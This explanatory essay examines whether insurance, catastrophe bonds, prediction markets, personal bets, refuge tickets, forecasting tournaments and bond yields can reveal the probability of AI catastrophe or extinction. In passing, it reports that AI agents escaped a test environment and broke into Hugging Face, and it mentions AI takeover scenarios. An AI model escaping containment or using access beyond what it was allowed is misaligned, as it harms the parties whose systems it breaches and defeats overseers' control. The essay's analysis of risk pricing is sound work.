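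An insurer might refuse AI cover because it thinks harm is likely, because it can't estimate the chance, or because it fears that all the claims will come at once.

Insurance and catastrophe bonds can usually be sold even when the chance of loss is high. In the second quarter of 2026, investors bought a US storm bond with an expected loss of 13.09% a year because it paid a 26% spread. If insurers were confident that AI harms were that common, they could charge accordingly, though some customers would no longer find the cover worth buying.

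Correlated claims better explain the missing billions in coverage. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business AI systems, according to Trout and colleagues, who advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a fault at one of those developers. Some cyber insurers already do.

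Insurers' ignorance of the risks probably explains the broadest exclusions. Berkley's wording would rule out even a claim over one libellous chatbot answer, which wouldn't threaten any insurer's solvency. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase over time, but this is a forecast of more lawsuits, not of a catastrophe. An insurer also gives up very little by asking permission for an exclusion, so the request is weaker evidence of its beliefs than turning away paying customers would be.

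In the example of 100 companies that rely on one model, cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% lowered the premium by only a tenth. If customers would pay no more than $200,000, the insurer would refuse to cover them at either probability. Insurers could therefore refuse cover whether AI disasters are fairly likely or very unlikely.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), co-written by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes catastrophe bonds sponsored by AI developers. It assumes that five developers each pay $10 million a year and that the bonds have a 2% expected loss. Adding four to six times the expected loss as compensation gives a yearly cost of 10% to 14%, so the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of coverage. The total yearly cost is five to seven times the expected loss, which is the multiple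 as Artemis defines it. Each developer would pay more or less depending on how an independent index rated its safety practices.

The proposal treats the bonds partly as a source of information. If investors refused to buy them at plausible prices, it argues, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Such a refusal would be weak evidence for the same reason that refusals by insurers are. Investors might also stay away because AI shares would probably crash when the bonds paid out. The proposal acknowledges this and suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

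Comparing developers looks more promising. If two developers sold bonds on the same day with the same trigger, and one had to pay 12% and the other 9%, the market's general appetite for risk would affect both rates about equally, so the gap would mostly reflect which developer investors thought was more dangerous. The gap would not show whether the chances of triggering the bonds were 2% and 1.5% or 0.2% and 0.15%. The proposal also considers a trigger based on AI losses across the whole industry, which would avoid arguments over blame but would not distinguish between developers.

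*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for harm from present-day systems, with yields that rise as a system becomes riskier or less predictable. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds would reveal much about extreme risks, because developers know far more than investors and somebody must still pay for an expensive assessment before the sale. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

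Other proposals would make insurance compulsory. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers to insure against events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and capping their liability. This follows the US system for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. A mandate would keep careful developers from dropping out of the insurance pool, and it would give every developer a premium that regulators could compare.

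Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, expect insurance to encourage better measurement of risk but doubt that it works unless developers are legally liable for harm. Weil proposes that courts award extra damages after near-catastrophes, because nobody could pay the damages for an actual catastrophe. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) compares this with Robin Hanson's plan to multiply damages for each danger sign, such as deception or self-improvement, that contributed to the harm. Under either plan, part of the premium would reflect the damages insurers expected courts to award, which may not match the chance of a catastrophe.

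*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest risks and charge developers fees based on a survey of experts. Anyone could read a probability directly from those fees, but only because the government had asked the experts for one.

### Three objections

The most common objection is the lack of past losses, and experience with cyber insurance partly supports it. AI Frontiers notes that some writers see cyber insurance as immature even after two decades and doubt that insurers can ever price the risks of advanced AI. Insurers do cover rare events without a long record, but they usually have a physical model. Engineers can simulate an earthquake that has never happened because they understand fairly well how faults and buildings behave, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI system seizing control of a power grid.

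Disputes over cause make the price harder to interpret. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, explains that a victim's cyber policy may well cover such an attack. The policy of the company that ran the agents may not, unless it covers a "system failure" or someone shows that the company did something wrong. Two insurers could therefore agree on the chance of an attack but charge different premiums because they expect different rulings.

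The last objection is that insurers and bond investors may not have enough money to cover an AI catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could bear AI losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not much more. All outstanding catastrophe bonds were worth $65.6 billion at the end of June. As with default swaps, buyers pay less for cover that the seller may be unable to honour. If insurers could meet only a tenth of the claims, an analyst who assumed they would pay in full would underestimate the chance of the disaster by a factor of about ten.

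## Why can no contract pay out on human extinction, and what can be used instead?

Customers pay less for insurance that may not pay out in full, and a contract on human extinction could never pay out because nobody would be left to claim the money. Suppose an exchange listed a five-year contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone. The buyer loses her money if humanity survives and can't collect if it doesn't, so the contract is worth nothing to her whether she puts the chance at 1% or 60%. The seller keeps her money if humanity survives, so he will sell at any price that compensates him for locking up his own stake.

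The price would settle at the interest that sellers give up. The earlier five-year contract on an impossible event could trade at 18 cents because its sellers' money earned no interest. At the same interest rates, a five-year contract on extinction would also trade at 18 cents, even if everyone expected extinction to happen.

A trader might still buy, hoping to sell at a higher price after frightening news, but the next buyer would be in the same position, and the last holder would get nothing. The price would therefore measure traders' guesses about one another. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, suggests that the missing payout is probably a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi list no extinction contracts.

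### Disasters that stop short of extinction

Contracts on smaller disasters lose their value gradually, as it becomes more likely that the exchange, the currency or the courts will fail too. Ignoring interest,

price = q × h × m

where q is the chance of the disaster, h is the chance that winners then receive money that still buys things, and m is how much more a dollar is worth then than now. The table gives every disaster a 2% chance. The values of h and m are invented.

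| What the disaster does | Chance that winners are paid (h) | Value of a dollar (m) | Price of a $1 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 1,000 people and leaves the economy unharmed | 100% | 1 | 2.0 cents |
| Shuts down a country's power grid for weeks | 95% | 1.5 | 2.9 cents |
| Brings down the banks in the exchange's home country | 40% | 3 | 2.4 cents |
| Destroys the currency and the courts | 5% | 4 | 0.4 cents |
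| Kills everyone | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The contract on a banking collapse looks nearly accurate only because two large errors almost cancel out. Prices stop being informative at about this level of severity, where the chance of getting paid is as hard to estimate as the chance of the disaster. The death toll is a poor guide to when this happens. Exchanges kept trading through Covid, which killed millions of people, whereas a cyberattack that wiped out bank records might stop every payout without killing anyone. The value of a payout also depends on where the trader lives. One Australian reader of the LessWrong post expects Australia's government to survive a nuclear war better than most. That would make a payout worth more to him than to other traders, but the contracts pay in US dollars.

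Extinction risk also distorts contracts that would otherwise pay normally. The post works out by how much. Write P(E) for the chance of some event, P(X) for the chance that everyone dies before the contract settles, and P(X|E) for the same chance if the event happens. Neither side of the trade cares about futures in which they are dead, so the break-even price is

P(E) × (1 − P(X|E)) / (1 − P(X))

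The price of a contract on an event reflects the chance of the event given that humanity survives. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people, half of such disasters go on to kill everyone before the contract settles, and nothing else threatens extinction. Then there is a 5% chance that the disaster happens and humanity survives, and a 95% chance that humanity survives overall, so the contract costs 5.3 cents when it should cost 10. Events that make extinction less likely are overpriced, usually only slightly. The post's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would interrupt the supply of advanced chips. On its rough figures for 2025, an invasion would cut the chance of extinction that year from 3% to 0.2%, so an invasion contract that should cost 9 cents would cost 9.27 cents.

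### Lending to people who expect the end

A pessimist can profit from being right if the money arrives before the event. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the idea of AI-driven extinction fanciful, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who fears it. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by January 1, 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky would therefore still owe the money if an AI disaster killed 90% of people.

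Let p be the chance that AI ends the world in time, and suppose both men discount later money at a rate r a year for ordinary reasons. The repayment is then worth (1 − p) × $200 / (1 + r)¹³ today. Setting that equal to $100 gives

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

If the interest rate r is zero, the bet breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction. The break-even chance falls to 35% at a rate of 2%, 17% at 4%, and zero at 5.5%. Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks extinction is more likely than the break-even chance, and Caplan expects to gain if he thinks it is less likely. So we can infer only that the break-even chance lies between their estimates, and a small change in the interest rate changes it a lot.

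Even this assumes that both men were choosing between spending money in 2017 and spending it in 2030. If Caplan would otherwise have bought government bonds, the chance of extinction doesn't affect his decision, because extinction would make both the bonds and Yudkowsky's promise worthless. He only has to compare what each would pay if the world survives. Caplan describes the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Similarly, if a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at 3% above inflation, he would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, so he should turn Caplan down however likely he thinks extinction is.

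Credit risk makes the terms of such a bet even harder to interpret. If bonds pay 2% above inflation, a lender on Caplan's terms breaks even at the same 35% as before when there is no risk of extinction and the 35% is entirely the chance that the borrower defaults.

In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on January 1, 2030 (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026). Doubling in under four years means a real interest rate of at least 19%. With r at 2%, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of extinction by then is about 46%, or at least 14% a year, compared with about 3% a year for Yudkowsky.

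Colbourn had other reasons to accept. In an earlier deal he had the lender's €10,000 sent to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. He also said he wanted to show publicly how serious he was. He offered to bet much more but found it hard to guarantee repayment, because he had heard that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their own view seriously. That inference seems too strong. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 60% still has a 40% chance of surviving with ruinous debts, and banks lend based on income, not beliefs about AI. But if enough people did borrow or spend for this reason, interest rates everywhere would rise, so those rates act as a loan bet for the whole economy.

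### Tickets to a shelter

Robin Hanson, who invented the market maker described earlier, looked for an asset that people could trade now and that would keep its value almost until extinction. In *Refuge Markets* he suggested tickets to a shelter, such as a mine stocked with years of food and power, where 80 residents could survive a wide range of disasters. Each ticket would entitle its holder to a place during a particular period, so its price would depend partly on the chance of a disaster in that period.

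The price of a refuge ticket would also depend on interest rates, local wealth and the demand for rooms. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with a nearby resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection. His indicator of disaster risk is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket. He estimates that a shelter for 36 people, with supplies for four years, would cost $2 million, or under $14,000 per person per year.

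Suppose a month in the resort costs $1,000, and that people would pay $1 million for a place in the refuge if they knew a disaster was coming. If the chance of a disaster that month is 0.1%, the protection is worth $1,000, so a refuge ticket costs $2,000, or twice as much as a resort ticket. But if people would pay only $100,000 for the place, the same price would imply a 1% chance. Nobody knows how much buyers value life in a bunker after a catastrophe, so the ratio of the two ticket prices is a poor guide to the level of risk. Changes in the ratio could be more useful, because a rise from two to three would mean that the risk had doubled, if people valued the refuge as before.

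A reader of Hanson's first post objected that whoever held power in a crisis would confiscate the tickets. Hanson later replied that prices stay useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honor the tickets. He added that when comparing policies, a broken promise matters only if it is more likely under one policy than another. AI poses a harder problem because a system that set out to kill everyone could search for the refuges, and the more likely traders thought this was, the less they would pay for tickets. Ticket prices would therefore mainly reflect the risk of pandemics, wars and other disasters that a bunker can withstand.

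The post *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises a problem that better shelters wouldn't solve. People who overestimate the risk of extinction steadily lose money and gradually leave the market, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, so the market doesn't correct them. The post proposes trading contracts on near misses instead, such as an asteroid passing between the Earth and the Moon, or the rate of accidents in biology laboratories. These events recur, and people survive them to settle the bets.

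### Contracts on warning signs

OpenAI's agents escaped into Hugging Face in July, which was a near miss of this kind. An exchange could list a contract on how many such escapes companies will report next year. People already bet on more distant signs of transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds growth or threatens human survival. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner staked $240,000 against them, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

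At those odds MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance is 20%. If a dollar is worth only half as much to them after such a boom, they need 33%. That is a fairly small correction compared with what it takes to get from a warning sign to extinction:

P(extinction) = P(sign) × P(extinction if the sign appears) + P(no sign) × P(extinction without it)

Suppose a perfect market gives a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people. If one in ten such disasters leads to extinction, this path adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If one in a thousand does, it adds 0.02 points. The price doesn't show which fraction is right, and it doesn't measure the risk of an AI takeover that comes without warning. A higher price could even mean a lower risk of extinction, since a frightening disaster might persuade governments to regulate AI before it became more dangerous.

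Historical patterns offer one possible bridge from small disasters to large ones. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding some death toll falls by a constant factor each time the toll doubles. With an exponent a,

P(more than D deaths) = P(more than d deaths) × (d / D)^a

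Hanson reports that, for wars and earthquakes, this pattern puts most of the expected harm in events that kill most people on Earth. If we apply the formula to AI and start from a 50% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, an exponent of 0.5 gives about a 1 in 5,700 chance of one that kills all eight billion, and an exponent of 1 gives about 1 in 16 million. AI has caused too few mass-casualty disasters for us to estimate the exponent. The formula also assumes that extinction would be a larger version of the same kind of accident, but an AI system trying to take over might cause no small disasters beforehand.

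### If the government acts

Governments also want to know which policies reduce the risk. An exchange could list two conditional contracts of the kind described earlier, each paying $1 if an AI disaster kills a million people. One would count only if the government adopts a licensing law, and the other only if it doesn't. The difference between their prices would not measure the law's effect, even though it appears to.

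Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. The chance of disaster is 20% if it is dangerous and 2% if it is safe, and a proposed law would halve either one. The government will pass the law with 80% probability if AI looks dangerous and 10% if it looks safe. When the law passes, AI is dangerous eight times out of nine, and a contract that pays $1 in a disaster is worth 9.0 cents. When the law fails, AI is dangerous only two times in eleven, and the contract is worth 5.3 cents. Even though traders have priced both contracts correctly, a law that halves the risk appears to raise it by more than two-thirds.

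Mask mandates could reduce deaths from Covid, but they are also more likely when many people are dying, so a correlation between mandates and deaths does not show what mandates cause (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) give a similar example about a health program in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. They also note that decision markets, which use market prices to choose a policy, must leave part of the choice to chance so that every policy has some probability of adoption. A government might accept a lottery for a minor rule, but is unlikely to accept one for a rule that it believes could prevent a catastrophe. Governments would also confuse correlation with cause if they used the prices of Hanson's refuge tickets to compare policies.

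### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Karger and colleagues ask forecasters directly what would happen if the government adopted a policy immediately and nothing else changed. Nobody can check the answer, because we only see what happens with the policy or without it, never both. Their method, reciprocal scoring, puts people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to match them is to do the same.

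Other outcomes are possible. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each win a prize if all three give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work, and in each case nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the careful work, 500 million is the only stable answer.

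The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices on June 30. One group competed for prizes based on actual outcomes. A second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group knew that its prizes would be awarded at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the controls. The first group did slightly better than the second on another measure, which used each person's full range of estimates.

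This shows that the method can motivate people about as well as real results do, but not that they can forecast extinction, because all the questions were about quantities less than a month away. The method also penalizes dissent. A forecaster who thinks the risk from AI is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, gets the best score by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues respond that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, so participants have little reason to expect others to be biased. That assumption is hard to defend on a question that no one can score.

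Srinivasan and colleagues turn the idea into a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and make their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid under Hanson's scoring rule, with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Suppose the scale of the payments, b, is $100, and a trader raises the forecast from 2% to 5%. If the market closes at 6%, she earns about $2.58. If it closes at 2%, she loses about $1.21.

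The final trader has seen everything an earlier trader saw plus several later forecasts, so she can't easily mislead him and does best by stating her real belief. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this for rational traders who don't care about risk, started from the same beliefs, and hold independent evidence. When each person's evidence is weaker, more forecasts must come between a trader and the end of the market, and halving the strength of the evidence roughly doubles the number needed. People who estimate the risk of extinction from AI mostly read the same few arguments, so their evidence is weak and shared. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit, and they report no experiments on the design.

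An ordinary market that settles at its own last price is weaker still, because nothing ties the price to the world. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organizers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but the traders had believed they would be paid based on the real results. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling markets on evidence that participants submit. It considers paying people to check one another's evidence, but finds that the usual guarantees of honesty don't fully carry over when the checkers are also trading.

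### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough attempt to estimate extinction risk without prices. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in teams, and revised their answers as they tried to persuade one another. The institute offered prizes for good arguments and used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. It defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

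The two groups disagreed most sharply about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion with money at stake. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

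The institute later checked the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores AI models actually reached on three tests.

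| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These results favor the experts on the speed of AI progress, but speed accounts for only part of the gap on extinction. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070, their median extinction forecast rose to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. The rest of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do, which test scores can't settle.

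### Are such numbers any use to governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable theory. Car insurers have accident records, and astronomers have counted thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate how much rarer the large ones are. Extinction by AI has neither a record nor a theory, so they consider the forecasts guesses, and the reasons tournament participants wrote down were mostly speculation that anybody might offer.

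A good track record doesn't help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the second forecaster is worse under a logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score. Telling 0.1% from 1% earlier took only 628 events because all of them were rare, whereas these two forecasters differ only on the one event in a hundred with a probability below 1%.

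Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that reciprocal scoring solves the problem. It assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which fails if there is little evidence to find. Now that the tournament has published its medians, future participants can score well by staying near them. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to become forecasters or AI researchers, which would push the estimates up. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

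A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. This seems right, and it weakens the essay's conclusion more than its criticism of the numbers. Neither side has resolved another reader's point that a forecast of extinction, like the price of a disaster contract that a regulator watches, already reflects whatever people are expected to do to prevent it.

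Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts, limited to the next one to five years, would save a huge number of lives on average. Rough numbers can also be enough for some decisions. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and the US government values each of 330 million American lives at $10 million, close to the figures its agencies use for safety rules. A measure that costs $10 billion is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.003%, and the median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters are far higher than that. A measure that costs $5 trillion is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1.5%, so the decision depends on which group's forecast is used.

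Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because the stakes are so large that a tiny made-up probability can justify almost anything, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Their objection is strongest against the $5 trillion measure. The assumed one-tenth cut in risk is also a guess, but if the risk is 0.38%, the cheaper measure would pay for itself even if it cut the risk by only a thousandth.

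## Should interest rates rise if investors expect an AI catastrophe?

A government bond pays its owner in any future where the owner is alive and the government is solvent. Lenders who think they may not live to be repaid should therefore want a higher interest rate, so bond yields could reflect a risk of extinction that prediction market contracts cannot price.

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish turned this idea into a forecasting method. They argued that people have little reason to save if they expect to die soon or to be far richer soon. Transformative AI could kill everyone or make everyone rich, and people who expected either outcome would save less. Borrowers would then have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) to attract the remaining savings.

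### An equation for the real interest rate

Suppose a saver can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year and get back e^r dollars, where r is the real interest rate. Her choice depends on five quantities:

- ρ is her impatience, the rate at which she discounts next year's enjoyment just because it comes later.
- δ is the yearly risk of extinction.
- g is the expected growth of her spending.
- γ is how much she dislikes uneven spending. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she spends twice as much, and if γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
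- σ is her uncertainty about growth, expressed as a standard deviation.

Write C₀ for her spending this year and C₁ for next year. She is content with the amount she saves when the last dollar lent is worth as much to her as the last dollar spent:

1 = e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−δ) × E[(C₁ / C₀)^(−γ)]

The right-hand side multiplies the repayment by the discount for impatience, the chance that she is alive, and the value of a dollar next year compared with this year. If growth is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the last factor equals exp(−γg + ½γ(γ+1)σ²). Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

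r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ(γ+1)σ²

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses an equivalent formula in which g is average log growth, so γ² replaces γ(γ+1).

With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ equal to 1, uncertainty of 2% and no extinction risk, the real rate is about 3%. The uncertainty term lowers it by 0.04 percentage points, because people save a little extra in case growth is lower than expected. If everyone were sure that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues collected never went above 5%.

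Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction over the next ten years and nothing else changes. The chance of surviving is e^(−10δ) = 0.9, so the yearly extinction risk δ is 1.05%, and the real rate on a ten-year bond rises by 1.05 percentage points. Americans aged about 60 already face a similar yearly chance of dying, and few of them stop saving because of it. This is consistent with the equation, which implies only that people facing such a risk want slightly more interest before they lend.

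The effect also depends on when the danger comes. If all of that 10% falls within the first ten years, the yield on a 30-year bond rises by only 0.35 points, because the compensation for the risk is spread over 30 years instead of ten. If the danger starts in year eleven, the ten-year yield doesn't change.

The extinction forecasts that most experts give would raise interest rates too little to detect. If the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, the AI experts' median forecast of 3% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament adds 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate, and the superforecasters' 0.38% adds 0.005. By comparison, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) reports that 30-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points when the US Treasury announced in August 2026 that it would double its buy-backs of long-term bonds. This routine debt management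 moved yields more than twice as much as the AI experts' median forecast would.

### Extinction and abundance raise rates alike

Suppose AI has some chance of raising growth from 2% to 30% a year, starting ten years from now. If it does, people thirty years from now would spend about 128 times as much as they would without AI. With γ equal to 1, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% as much to them, so a bond that pays out that year would be worth almost as little to them as if they had died. The table shows how much the prospects of faster growth and of catastrophe each add to the yield on a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years.

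| Chance within 30 years | Added by extinction (percentage points) | Added by a 30% growth boom (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 2.31 | 2.28 |

Someone who sees only the yield cannot tell which column applies, because an investor who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone will ask for the same interest rate as one who thinks it has a 20% chance of making everyone extremely rich.

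The table also shows why the 31% figure is misleading when investors are unsure whether a boom will happen. Certainty of a boom adds 28 percentage points to the yield, but a 20% chance adds less than one, because the bond keeps its full value if no boom happens. A low yield is therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom, but only weak evidence that they think one is unlikely.

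The abundance half of the argument has a further weakness. The economist Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If AI led to a treatment that added 20 healthy years to people's lives, a dollar might be worth more after the boom than before it, so people would save to afford the treatment and rates would fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could remove the effect of growth on rates, and that the same could happen if people judged their income only against other people's. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. But then hope and fear of AI would push the yield in different directions, and it could stay the same even if investors felt a lot of both.

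### The evidence and the conclusion in 2023

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates. They measured real rates directly from bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and took ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. They removed default risk with the same rule that gave CoreWeave's chance of default, assuming 60% recovery. When forecasters raised their growth estimate by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, with an average of 0.53.

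Real rates rose with expected growth in every version of the test, but changes in expected growth explained 10% or less of the changes in real rates. The data also come from economies whose expected growth varied by a few points, so using them to predict the effect of 30% growth is a long extrapolation. If the slope of 0.53 held at 30% growth, the rate would rise by about 15 points, not 28.

They also compared real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher rates came before faster growth. They warn that these observations overlap. The US figures begin in 1999, so by 2022 they covered only two separate ten-year periods. None of this evidence bears on extinction, because no one has ever been able to check whether bond prices reflected that risk correctly.

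The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and it had been below zero as recently as that March. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect a high probability of either explosive growth or extinction over the next 30 to 50 years, and that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. This meant that either transformative AI was further off than many researchers thought or the market was badly wrong.

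*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes the same argument more forcefully, citing a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with the development of human-level AI within 20 years. The one-year rate is poor evidence for that claim, because a one-year bond is repaid long before 2043. The paper also cites the 30-year rate of 1.6%, which was the relevant figure.

### Yields in 2026

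Rates are no longer low. Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS) are US government bonds whose yield is the return above inflation. The 30-year TIPS yield averaged −0.44% in November 2021, 1.40% in December 2022 and 2.73% in May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED table *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. On August 20 the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at 2.973%, which Enna calls the highest yield at such an auction since October 2001. By November 23 the yield was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site.

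Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds, which don't protect against inflation, have risen too. The ten-year yield passed its 2007 peak around the start of October, even though inflation was cooling (Ehsan 2026, *The 10-Year Yield Just Broke Its 2007 Peak*). On December 2 it was about 5.06%, and the 30-year yield was about 5.41% (More, *US Treasury yields rise as 10-year tops 5% on higher oil prices*).

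Someone who believes that transformative AI is near could see the rise in interest rates as a sign that investors are slowly coming to agree. A 30-year inflation-linked bond bought at the end of 2022 has lost roughly 30% of its value after inflation, so anyone who followed the advice to bet on rising rates has done well. A sceptic can answer that the bet would have been just as profitable without AI if governments had borrowed more and a war had pushed up oil prices.

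How much of the 3.19% might be due to AI depends on what the yield would have been without it. If it would have been 3%, as in the equation's ordinary case, AI accounts for at most 0.19 points. That corresponds to about a 6% chance that the next 30 years bring either extinction or a boom large enough to make the repayment unimportant. But the 30-year real yield averaged about 0.7% from 2012 through 2021. If that is the baseline, AI could account for up to 2.5 points, which corresponds to a 53% chance of the same outcomes. Nobody knows which baseline is right, and economists have never agreed on why rates were so low in the 2010s.

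Both figures also leave out every other cause of the rise. Between February 27, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and early September, the ten-year yield rose by 0.83 points. Real yields made up 0.76 points of that, according to Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026). The article attributes the rise to federal debt of $40 trillion, heavy company borrowing and a change in who buys Treasuries. Private investors, who are more sensitive to price than central banks, now own about 75% of them, compared with roughly 50% a decade ago. Enna also cites the inflation shock from the war. In early December, traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase that month at over 90%.

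Lenders may also worry that the government won't repay them in full. Enna first called TIPS a no-risk investment, then changed this to "near-zero-risk" after a reader objected. If investors saw a 0.5% chance each year of losing 40% of their money, that would add 0.2 percentage points to the yield, as much as the 6% chance of an AI transformation would.

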